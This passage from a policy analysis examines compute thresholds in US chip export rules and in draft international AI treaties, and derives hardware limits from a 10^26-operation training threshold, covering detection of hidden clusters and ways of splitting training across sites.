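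The drafters presumably chose a volume because computers that work on one problem need short, fast links. A volume limit, unlike adjusted peak performance, also counts networked servers. An operator could get around it by spreading the servers out so that each eight-chip H100 server had a little over 6 cubic metres to itself. One rack and its share of the aisle occupy roughly that much space in a hall with a 3-metre ceiling, so an operator who put only one server in each rack might stay outside the definition, but would need longer cables and a larger building.

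The limit is also far below what a frontier training run requires. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 1,500 H100s would take more than five years to perform 10^26 operations. In 90 days they could perform about 4.6 × 10^24 operations, somewhat more than was used to train DeepSeek-V3.

### Model weights as a controlled item

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set limits on both the models produced by large training runs and the chips used in them.

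A new entry on the control list, 4E091, covered the parameters, or weights, of any model trained with 10^26 operations or more, counting later fine-tuning. Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. Officials would have presumed denial for all but the United States' 18 closest partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and most exports to companies from those countries would have qualified for an exception. The entry covered only the weights, so customers abroad could still have used the models over the internet.

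The Bureau gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. First, weights of models trained with less computation were already stored around the world, and foreign developers also offered such models, so controlling them would have achieved nothing. Second, government experts expected the next generation, trained with about 10^26 operations, to make weapons development and other dangerous activities significantly easier. These reasons resemble the lower and upper bounds in the 1995 supercomputer study, but the second was a forecast about models that hardly existed yet.

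The entry also exempted models with published weights and any unpublished model less capable than the best published one. The minimum capability subject to control would therefore have risen whenever a developer published a model more capable than any published before. Every weaker model would have been exempt, however much computing had gone into it.

The Bureau also claimed authority over some models trained abroad. US rules already cover certain goods from foreign factories whose main equipment depends on American technology. The Bureau treated a training cluster as a factory, its chips as the main equipment and the weights as the product. It therefore restricted a product because of the machines that made it, which is the reverse of the missile regime's practice of restricting factories because of the rockets they can make.

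### The quotas

The same rule required a licence to send chips in the upper tier, 3A090.a, anywhere. It left the strict treatment of China unchanged and let companies from the 18 partner countries buy without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. Every other country had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. Officials would presume approval up to the quota and refuse licences beyond it. A government that gave security assurances could have its quota doubled.

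Companies that passed a security review had separate, much larger quotas. According to Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, chips sent to them did not count against the host country's total. Small orders needed no licence.

The quotas look arbitrary in TPP but are round numbers of H100s. Those for reviewed companies are exact multiples of 15,825, which is one more than the H100's TPP. The last column below assumes 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and a single cluster containing all the chips:

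| Limit | Million TPP | H100s | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer's imports per year without a licence | 26.9 | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| One country's quota, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 50,000 | 59 days |
| One reviewed company in one country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 73 days |
| One reviewed company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 9 days |

A country that put its whole quota into one cluster could therefore have trained a model at the 10^26 threshold in about two months, or in half that time with 8-bit arithmetic. Even a buyer who relied only on the exemption for small orders, using it in full each January, could have reached 10^26 operations in a little more than two and a half years.

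The Bureau wrote that it set the quotas for reviewed companies by studying how large a cluster the biggest models need and how fast those clusters would grow. It did not derive the quotas from the 10^26 threshold. The quota for reviewed companies was meant to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the frontier, which explains why it rose eightfold in two years. This is as close as any US rule has come to deriving a hardware limit from what training requires, although the Bureau did not publish its analysis.

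The Bureau gave no such calculation for the quota of 790 million TPP. It wrote only that the country quotas would let buyers develop any model short of the frontier. That was plausible for 2027 under its own projections, when the quota's 50,000 H100s would be less than a sixth of a cluster one generation behind. In early 2025, however, a country's quota was larger than a cluster one generation behind at that time. Because the quota was fixed, it would have become strict only as frontier clusters grew.

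The rule also required companies from the partner countries to certify that they would not rent customers from other countries enough computing power to train a model covered by 4E091. They would have had to estimate how many chips that would take and for how long, since even a small cluster can eventually perform 10^26 operations.

None of this took effect in practice. In May 2025, when exporters were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that industry and US partners had protested against it. The government did not formally remove most of the rule, including entry 4E091, until November 2026.

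### Licences for named models

By then the government had restricted models by another method. In June 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

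The directive was broader than 4E091 because it covered use of the models as well as possession of their weights, but narrower because it applied to only two products of one company. It named specific products, as the US-Japanese list of supercomputers from 1984 had done. Naming products is quick and leaves no doubt about what is covered, but other developers cannot tell from it whether their own models will be restricted later.

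Woodward and Rogoyski report that the models' ability to find critical security flaws in software prompted the directive. Officials can test for that ability directly. But they can't derive a hardware limit from the test unless they also know how much training produces the ability, and that amount changes as training methods improve.

### The rolling technical threshold

A proposal from Congress started from the balance between two countries. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, who chaired the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to propose a "rolling technical threshold" for chip sales to China. It had two parts:

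- American companies could sell China chips only slightly better than the best one that Chinese factories could make in commercial quantities.
- China's total AI computing power, counting both imported and domestic chips, could not exceed 10% of the US total.

Under the first part, the Commerce Department would set limits on TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth, and revise them after a yearly intelligence assessment of Chinese production. The second part was meant to prevent what Moolenaar called "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips", in which China buys so many permitted chips that the limit on each chip hardly matters.

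The 10% share cannot produce the chip limits by itself. It fixes only a total:

number of chips China may import = (10% of US computing power − Chinese production) ÷ computing power of each chip

Moolenaar's letter put US companies' deployments in 2025 at about 14 million AI chips and Huawei's output at no more than 200,000. In a simplified case where these were all the chips either country had and each matched an H100, China could reach 10% of the US total by importing either 1.2 million H100s or about 8 million of the much weaker H20s. Because the 10% limit doesn't determine how powerful each chip may be, the proposal needed a second basis, China's own best chip, for the technical limits.

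The share also has little to do with a training threshold. In this example China would have the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, which in a single cluster at 40% utilisation would perform 10^26 operations in about two days. The cap is a way to preserve an American lead, and it would permit ever larger Chinese training runs as long as American computing power grew faster.

Moolenaar objected to limits defined by American technology, such as a rule that China may buy the fourth-best US chip, because Chinese buyers would then benefit from every new American generation. His limits would instead rise with Chinese progress. The supercomputer limits of the late 1990s also followed what buyers could get elsewhere, but Moolenaar kept the 10% share as an upper limit.

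The practical difficulty is measurement, because officials would need to know how many chips China makes, smuggles and already owns, as well as the total for the United States. The January 2026 rule avoids most of this problem, because sellers can count their own shipments. But its 50% limit applies to each chip model separately, so it does not restrict China's total.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

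Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could usually rent it abroad. The Bureau advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of that gap. Exporters now need a licence to send listed AI chips, or computers containing them, to any data centre in the world that they know will supply a "significant" volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is in one of these places. Officials decide on applications case by case.

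Morrison Foerster gives the definition of "significant" as access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, either at one data centre or across linked ones. Data centres are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. In chips, the threshold is:

| Chip | TPP | Number that reaches 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 759 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 759 |
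| B200 | About 36,000 | About 330 |

That is 95 standard eight-chip H100 servers, or fewer than five of Nvidia's 72-chip B200 racks. It is about half the 2022 threshold for a supercomputer, and less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer in most countries import each year. The Bureau considered the larger amount too small to present a significant security risk at the time, but it did not extend the exemption to Chinese companies.

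The Bureau's stated aim is to keep restricted companies from obtaining enough computing power to train or run advanced models. It does not express that aim as a number of operations, and the limit of 758 H100s does not match any operations threshold in current law. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would need about ten and a half years to perform 10^26 operations. A developer would need 43 times as many to finish in 90 days. In that time, the permitted 758 could perform only 2.3 × 10^24 operations, about 70% of DeepSeek-V3's training compute.

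A low threshold makes more sense as a safeguard against splitting. If the limit were just below what a frontier run needs, a developer could rent slightly less than the limit at each of two sites. The provision on linked data centres also addresses splitting when the chips are used for training. Chips at separate sites can train one model only if they exchange data, and the link they use may bring the sites under a single limit. Running a finished model requires no such link, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s at each of 20 unconnected data centres and serve different customers from each. It could also use them to generate answers for reinforcement learning, which requires less frequent communication than the training computation itself.

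A data centre that starts to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies needs a licence, even if it bought its chips for other customers. One that was already doing so has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. The Bureau also now requires a licence for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, but it exempts American companies there.

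One exemption from the licence requirement covers commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos to show users of shops and social media, because the Bureau does not think they pose the same threat. These systems can run on the same chips as language models, so a data centre applying the exemption would have to know what its customer's programs were doing, as well as who the customer was.

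### Objections and early effects

The Bureau defends the rule as a "logical extension" of the controls on shipping chips. If a company may not import an H100, it makes little sense to let it rent thousands of them in Malaysia. Moolenaar had made a similar point in his letter, but he wanted to let Chinese customers rent chips from American cloud companies up to the technical limits that apply to sales. He thought this would keep those customers dependent on American technology and let the cloud companies check their identities, log their jobs and stop frontier training runs.

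Some of the criticism concerns how officials wrote the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a Bureau rule that the Bureau had not written. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deals contestable. The firm also advises companies to consider commenting on the 12 million TPP threshold and on how officials will add up linked sites. An operator that balances its workloads across a continent might have its sites counted as one.

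The risk to suppliers was clear even before the rule took effect. Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

According to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026), rental prices for Nvidia's B300 were falling within a week of the rule taking effect, and data centres in Asia were looking for American customers. *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that by early December the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. These reports suggest that Chinese companies had been renting well above the threshold and that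 at least some suppliers expect the government to enforce the rule.

SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may respond by training models at home and running them abroad. That would fit the threshold, since running a model is easier to divide among unconnected sites than training one. Training at home would still require chips, but the firm's data indicate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have already reached China, and a limit on rented computing power does not apply to them. That would be about a million chips if each were an H100 drawing roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

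## Draft AI treaties that start from a training threshold

Unlike nearly all of the US limits on total computing power, several draft international agreements start from what a training run needs. They set an amount of training compute that nobody may exceed, and some also limit the hardware anyone may operate without supervision.

The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, as a threat to human survival. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building it. The main limits are:

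| What the draft limits | Limit | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| A training run | 10^22 FLOP | Needs advance approval and monitoring |
| A set of AI chips | 16 H100-equivalents of processing power, or 1,280 GB of memory | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

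The draft calls a set of chips that exceeds either hardware limit a covered chip cluster. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify, but two would not. Two servers have a combined TPP of 253,184, about 2% of the threshold in the US remote-access rule. Because exceeding either limit is enough, an owner could not escape supervision by weakening only one property, as Nvidia did when it slowed the A800's links to stay under US export limits.

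### From 10^24 operations to 16 chips

Scher and colleagues assume training in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, which gives each H100 about 989 trillion useful operations a second. That equals the chip's full 16-bit speed. The largest unsupervised cluster would therefore need:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or 2 years

It would reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days. A cluster with the same TPP could halve both times by training in 4-bit arithmetic, which some newer chips support.

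The hardware limit thus follows from the training limit once someone chooses how long a forbidden run should take. The run would take one year with 32 chips and four years with eight. The draft calls two years "somewhat impractical" but does not derive that figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, sees economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months. If the limit were based on a nine-month run, it could be about 43 H100s. A secret project with no other route to a powerful model might still accept a much longer run.

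The authors also chose 16 for reasons mostly unrelated to training time. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A lower limit would require inspectors to find smaller clusters, while a higher one would make it easier to combine several unsupervised clusters. The authors would consider lowering the limit to eight.

The same hardware limit does not enforce the two lower training limits. An unsupervised cluster could exceed 10^22 operations in just over a week, as the paper acknowledges, and 10^23 in 73 days. To make a run of 10^22 operations take two years, the draft would have to limit each owner to a sixth of the computing power of an H100, or about half that of an RTX 4090 gaming card.

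The training limits are judgements. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says its researchers would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities before training it or knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. The researchers chose 10^24 operations because it is slightly below what developers used for near-frontier models such as DeepSeek-V3, which leaves some margin for better training methods. MIRI describes the choice as a gamble that this is not enough compute to train a superintelligence. The missile regime's 500 kg threshold, by contrast, corresponded to the weight of a known object, a crude nuclear weapon.

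The authors chose 10^22 operations as a lower limit because they thought hobbyists would not reach it by accident and because models trained at that scale had so far appeared harmless. They set the 10^23 limit to address the 50 to 100 models that developers had already trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Many of these models have public weights, so governments cannot stop people from using them, but they may be able to prevent large modifications.

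### Memory and links between clusters

The memory limit of 1,280 GB is the combined memory of 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues included it to hinder developers who spread one training run across many small clusters. In the simplest version of this method, each cluster holds a full copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 GB is enough to train a model with 80 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would need more than eight times as much memory.

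A training run of 10^24 operations would still fit within the memory limit, because a model with 80 billion parameters reaches that total after about 2.1 trillion tokens. The limit therefore restricts the size of the model more than the amount of training. The limit also covers some clusters with little processing power; for example, fourteen Nvidia H20s exceed it but have only about as much processing power as two H100s.

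Chips in different places count as one cluster if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or if their owner networks them to work on the same task. The authors chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Like the US limit on memory density, the figure is based on a gap between existing products.

It is nevertheless a plausible figure for training. Suppose two 16-chip clusters share the training of a model with 70 billion parameters. They process 4 million tokens in each step, then send each other a 16-bit correction for every parameter:

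| | One cluster | Two clusters linked at 25 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 106 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Exchange between clusters | None | 45 seconds |
| Total per step | 106 seconds | 98 seconds |

The second cluster hardly helps unless the chips can calculate while they exchange data. The same is true of a larger model, because the calculation and the exchange grow in proportion. But if the clusters exchanged corrections only once every hundred steps, they would need a hundredth of the bandwidth, which many ordinary internet connections provide. The rule about working on the same task would still cover the clusters, but inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing. The draft also restricts research into training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, since a limit on links cannot stop such methods.

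In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a ceiling on training compute. They would use memory speed and interconnect only for secondary checks, because they consider both too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger.

Scher and colleagues would let the coalition's technical body restrict links, processing speed and memory bandwidth inside monitored facilities, to separate the permitted running of models from forbidden training. These limits could in principle follow from how the two tasks differ, since training with 2025 methods needs much faster links than running a model. The technical body could also restrict numerical precision, to tell AI from other computing. The draft gives no figures for these limits.

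### Warning time

Dividing a limit on training compute by a limit on cluster speed gives the shortest time in which a cluster at the speed limit could carry out a forbidden run. Other governments would have roughly that much warning if they noticed the run at the start.

Two other proposals give both kinds of figure. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) is a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list its limits alongside those of three other proposals. The physicist Anthony Aguirre set out the other pair of limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, also combined a training threshold with a cluster speed in its reporting rules, according to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. The table assumes 16-bit arithmetic at full speed:

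| Proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | Speed (FLOP/s) | Equivalent in H100s | Time at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, prohibited | 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 16 | 2 years |
| *A Narrow Path*, prohibited | 10^27 | 10^19 | 10,100 | 3.2 years |
| *A Narrow Path*, licensed | 10^25 | 10^17 | 101 | 3.2 years |
| *Keep the Future Human*, prohibited | 10^27 | 10^20 | 101,000 | 116 days |
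| *Keep the Future Human*, reported | 10^25 | 10^18 | 1,010 | 116 days |
| US order of 2023, reported | 10^26 | 10^20 | 101,000 | 12 days |

Real runs would take longer. At 40% utilisation, the run that *A Narrow Path* prohibits would take almost eight years, and the run in the US order would take about a month.

With a warning time of three years, inspectors who visited once a year would have several chances to stop a run, but a warning time of twelve days would require almost continuous monitoring. Aguirre's reporting rules would begin with quarterly estimates, so a regulator might receive only one report during a run of 116 days.

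Aguirre's figure is a warning time only if the speed limit also applies to training, and it apparently does not. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the same work, applies the limit to how fast a model produces outputs, and *Example implementation of a gate closure*, an appendix, describes it as a limit "for inference", meaning running the model. A developer with 400,000 H100s could therefore reach 10^27 operations in about a month at full speed and then run the finished model more slowly. The two limits restrict different activities, so the speed limit does not follow from the training limit.

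Scher and colleagues warn that if a model can already do much of the work of AI research, governments must control how people run it as well as how they train models. A hardware limit based only on training time does not address the danger from running such a model.

### Finding hidden clusters

A long warning time helps little if nobody notices the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for international agreements, some of which set no threshold, and asked which of the proposed measures would still work if dangerous models needed less and less compute. They divided enforcement into three tasks.

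The first is to stop forbidden training in known facilities. Inspectors, cameras and power meters can monitor a small facility much as they do a large one, and governments can cut its power as a last resort. Lower thresholds would cover more facilities and raise the cost, but these measures would still work.

The second task is to track new chips from the factory to a monitored facility. This is possible because few companies can make them. Three firms produce HBM, for example, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If the threshold fell far enough, a secret factory could become practical, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to be larger and easier to find than the clusters that would matter at that threshold.

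They expect the third task, finding clusters that nobody has declared, to fail first. Much of their evidence concerns cooling and electricity:

| H100s | Power | Cooling | How easy it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plants | Unusual for a building of only about 2,000 m² |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those of hospitals and supermarkets | Hard to distinguish from other buildings |
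| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor units | Fits inside a 12-metre container |

In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Sales records are another source of evidence. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

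The estimate that clusters below about 10,000 H100s are hard to find comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. The estimate also assumes nobody is trying to hide the cluster. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

*A Narrow Path* would prohibit clusters faster than about 10,000 H100s. The limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues is about 600 times lower, and MIRI admits that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably. Under the draft's assumptions, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in 28 hours. The training limit would have to be about 6 × 10^26 operations for such a cluster to need two years to reach it.

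A treaty must therefore trade off a low training limit, a long warning time and clusters large enough for satellites to find. Scher and colleagues keep the first two and rely on sales records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to find small clusters. Better training methods would also shorten the warning time for any given level of capability.

### What counts as an AI chip

Scher and colleagues define AI chips as specialised circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", and add that a more precise definition belongs in an annex. Hardware designed for other purposes may also count if people can effectively repurpose it. The first part of the definition resembles the missile regime's "designed or modified", and the second part resembles its "usable in". A broad reading of the second part could include gaming cards, and 48 RTX 4090s would exceed the limit on processing power.

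The authors accept that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. They intend to avoid the problem by measuring the whole cluster and monitoring any chips that someone could configure for AI. But their definition of a covered chip cluster refers to "AI chips", so the annex would still have to specify which processors count. The authors suggest large amounts of HBM and specialised matrix-multiplication units as possible identifying features, but give no minimum for either. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards and general-purpose processors from their analysis.

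The draft defines the wider category of advanced computer chips by a measurable feature, a manufacturing process of 28 nanometres or finer. Exports of these chips to countries outside the agreement would need authorisation, even for chips unrelated to AI. The draft leaves the list of chip-making equipment, the definition of a chip factory and the methods of monitoring production to annexes.

Scher and colleagues compare this division of work to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the details of inspections to later agreements between each country and the IAEA. The treaty's phrase "especially designed or prepared" is an equally close parallel, because suppliers turned it into the trigger list, much as the drafters of an AI annex would have to decide which chips, memory and networking equipment to include.

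Aguirre's proposal depends less on a list. Chips would have one built-in security feature that let them connect only to approved chips, and another that stopped them from working unless someone renewed their licence. A regulator could use the first feature to limit the size of clusters directly. But Aguirre acknowledges that as chips get faster, a fixed speed limit would apply to smaller clusters and eventually perhaps to single chips.

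### Ordinary research

The most obvious objection to the limits Scher and colleagues propose is that they are far too low. California's law applies from 10^26 operations, which would take the largest unsupervised cluster 200 years. A model with only one billion parameters passes 10^22 operations after about 1.7 trillion training tokens. Many university groups have more than 16 H100s, and some train models of this size.

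MIRI replies that the limits have to be cautious because nobody knows where the danger begins. It also argues that 10^24 operations will produce a more capable model by the time an agreement takes effect, which it expected to take one or two years. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could make exceptions, even above 10^24, for work such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored data centre, but could still use them remotely, as cloud customers do.

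This addresses the concern about hobbyists and many applied projects better than the concern about AI research. Before any run above 10^22 operations, a developer would have to submit all its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The run could use only techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues accept that their restrictions may have to be "somewhat broad within AI", since better training methods would let developers build dangerous models with less compute. A university group with a promising new method could therefore test it only below 10^22 operations, unless the coalition added the method to the list or made an exception.

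## A worked derivation from 10^26 operations

The threshold of 10^26 operations in three US state laws can serve as the counterpart of the missile regime's 500 kg over 300 km. To turn it into hardware, a list-maker has to decide how long the run may last and how well it uses its chips, which the laws leave open. With 120 days and 40% utilisation, the peak throughput needed is:

10^26 ÷ (120 × 86,400 × 0.4) ≈ 2.4 × 10^19 operations per second

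About 24,400 H100s reach that speed in 16-bit arithmetic, with a combined TPP of about 386 million. The result changes in proportion to each assumption. A developer who takes 240 days or trains in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation needs half as many chips.

### Chips

A slower chip only means more chips:

| Chip | TPP | Number needed for 10^26 operations in 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | About 36,000 | 10,700 |
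| H100 | 15,824 | 24,400 |
| A100 | 4,992 | 77,300 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 163,000 |
| A chip a tenth as fast as the H100 | 1,582 | 244,000 |

All five clusters perform the same number of operations in the same time, so the threshold sets a total without setting a speed for each chip. To derive a limit per chip, the list-maker has to explain why a builder could not make up for slower chips by using more of them. The reason could be cost, power or the size of the largest workable cluster.

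A limit on chips' speed per dollar can be derived from the cost of the system. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 24,400 of them would cost about $760 million. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the release prices of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled about every five years. Since the chips' 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, their speed per dollar doubled about every two years. A builder who could get only chips four years older would therefore pay roughly four times as much, or $3 billion. That would stop a university, but probably not a government or a large technology company.

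A cap on power sets a minimum efficiency for the chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including their share of the server and cooling, the H100s draw about 34 megawatts. To stay below 10 megawatts, the size above which a satellite search found every data centre in its sample, the builder would need chips with a TPP of at least 39 per watt. The H100 has about 11. The power consumption of Nvidia's chips doubles only every 15 years, much more slowly than their performance, so their efficiency doubles about every 1.6 years. At that rate, chips about three years newer than the H100 would meet the minimum.

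The third premise, a maximum cluster size, does give a speed. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that with present technology nobody could efficiently train with more than 2 × 10^28 operations in three months, because moving data would take longer than calculating. At 40% utilisation, that corresponds to about 6.5 million H100s. With that many chips working together, each needs a TPP of only 59 to reach 10^26 operations in 120 days, which an ordinary laptop's built-in graphics can provide. The estimate assumes much better links than laptops have, but a control-list entry based on a physical maximum would still cover almost everything.

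Assuming a practical maximum cluster size gives a more usable figure. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that clusters of more than 100,000 chips are now outgrowing single data centres. If no one could run more than 100,000 chips as one cluster, the limit would be a TPP of about 3,860, which would control the A100 but not the H20. However, this assumption reflects how companies build now, and it will fail as they learn to join sites together.

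A centrifuge builder has no such freedom with rotors, because a weak alloy bursts at a lower speed and adding a second weak rotor does not let the first spin faster. Chips have few properties that adding more chips cannot make up for. One is sequential speed, because each training step must end before the next can start. But at 60 million tokens a step, the run described here would take about 304,000 steps of 34 seconds each. A signal between chips takes millionths of a second, so each step leaves ample time for slower hardware.

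### Memory

The size of the model determines how much memory the run needs. DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model in 2022 produced a common rule of thumb, that a developer gets the most from a given amount of compute with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives:

N = √(10^26 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.91 trillion parameters

The model would train on about 18 trillion tokens. At 16 bytes per parameter, its training state takes up 14.6 terabytes, which fits in the memory of 183 H100s. The full cluster of 24,400 chips has more than 130 times as much memory, so one copy spread evenly across it would take up only 0.6 gigabytes per chip.

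Developers often depart from the 20-token rule. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, describes an open model that finished pretraining on 5 November 2026. It also used 18 trillion tokens, but only 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters are active for each token, so it had nearly 800 tokens per active parameter. Its training took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a fortieth of the threshold, but by the same 16-byte rule it needed 8.6 terabytes of memory, more than half as much as the run at the threshold. Scaled up to 10^26 operations in the same proportions, such a model would need about 54 terabytes, or 680 H100s. The memory needed for a given number of operations therefore depends on the type of model, but in both cases it is under 3% of the cluster's memory.

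These figures are for memory capacity, but training also requires little memory bandwidth. A chip that processes 4,096 tokens at a time with 16-bit parameters performs about 4,096 operations for each byte of parameters it reads. An H100 at 40% utilisation therefore has to read parameters at only 97 GB/s, while its memory can deliver 3,350 GB/s. Reading and writing intermediate results can raise the requirement several times over, but a limit on HBM would still have to be based on something other than the main phase of training.

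### Links between copies

A cluster of this size holds many copies of the model, and each processes part of the tokens in a step. At the end of the step, the copies average their corrections so they all continue with the same parameters. The assumed 60 million tokens per step is close to practice. DeepSeek-V3 used 63 million, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), and the Marin model used 46 million.

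Each copy sends a two-byte correction for every parameter and receives the average back, which comes to about 3.7 terabytes:

3.7 TB ÷ 34 s ≈ 107 GB/s

That figure is for the whole copy, however many chips it occupies. Imbue, an AI company, built a cluster of 4,088 H100s in which each chip had its own network link of 400 gigabits per second, or 100 GB/s counting both directions. One such link could almost carry a whole copy's traffic. If 183 chips share that traffic, each must carry about 0.6 GB/s, a thousandth of the 600 GB/s in the 2022 US rule.

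The requirement also depends on how often the copies exchange corrections. If they do so every 100 steps, the requirement falls to about 1.1 GB/s, or 8.6 gigabits per second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) recounts that the 2023 US executive order required reports on clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking. Copies that exchanged corrections every nine steps could have stayed within the networking limit.

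### Links inside a copy

Traffic inside a copy is much heavier. Suppose that the model has 126 layers, each 24,576 values wide, which gives 0.91 trillion parameters, and that eight H100s share the work on each layer. For every token, the eight chips combine their partial results four times per layer. A chip sends and receives 24,576 two-byte values each time, or 393 kilobytes in total, and its share of the arithmetic takes 13.7 microseconds:

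393 kB ÷ 13.7 µs ≈ 29 GB/s

The chips are mostly idle while they wait for each other's results. To keep the waiting to about a tenth of the time, their links have to be ten times as fast, at 290 GB/s instead of 29 GB/s.

Developers cannot put off these exchanges for 100 steps, because the next layer needs the results immediately. Using more, slower chips does not help either. If 80 chips, each a tenth as fast as an H100, share a layer, each must still move 393 kilobytes in 13.7 microseconds. Chips resemble rotors in this one respect, because adding more of them does not lower what each one must do.

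But the builder can divide the model differently. DeepSeek avoided splitting individual matrices across chips. A builder can also give each server its own block of layers, so that data cross between servers only at the boundaries. With eight H100s to a block, about 1.3 GB/s would cross each boundary. How much slow links reduce performance depends on how well the engineers divide the model. SkyPilot's *Grace Blackwell needs a new scheduler* reports that a training job can lose 43% of its performance when it runs over the network between servers instead of Nvidia's own links. However, *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pretraining a model with about a trillion parameters on shared public machines in Europe, which specialists had considered unfeasible, partly because of bottlenecks in the links.

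### Low-communication training

Most methods for reducing the traffic between copies are based on DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each copy trains alone on its own share of the data for a set number of steps, then sends out the change in its parameters since the last exchange. A second procedure averages these changes, applies the result to the shared parameters and sends the updated parameters back to every copy. According to Epoch AI, the original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance.

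At 500 steps, each copy in the run described here would need 1.7 gigabits per second. Half of that is upload, about 14 times the upload speed of a typical home connection, but a business with a good fibre line could provide it.

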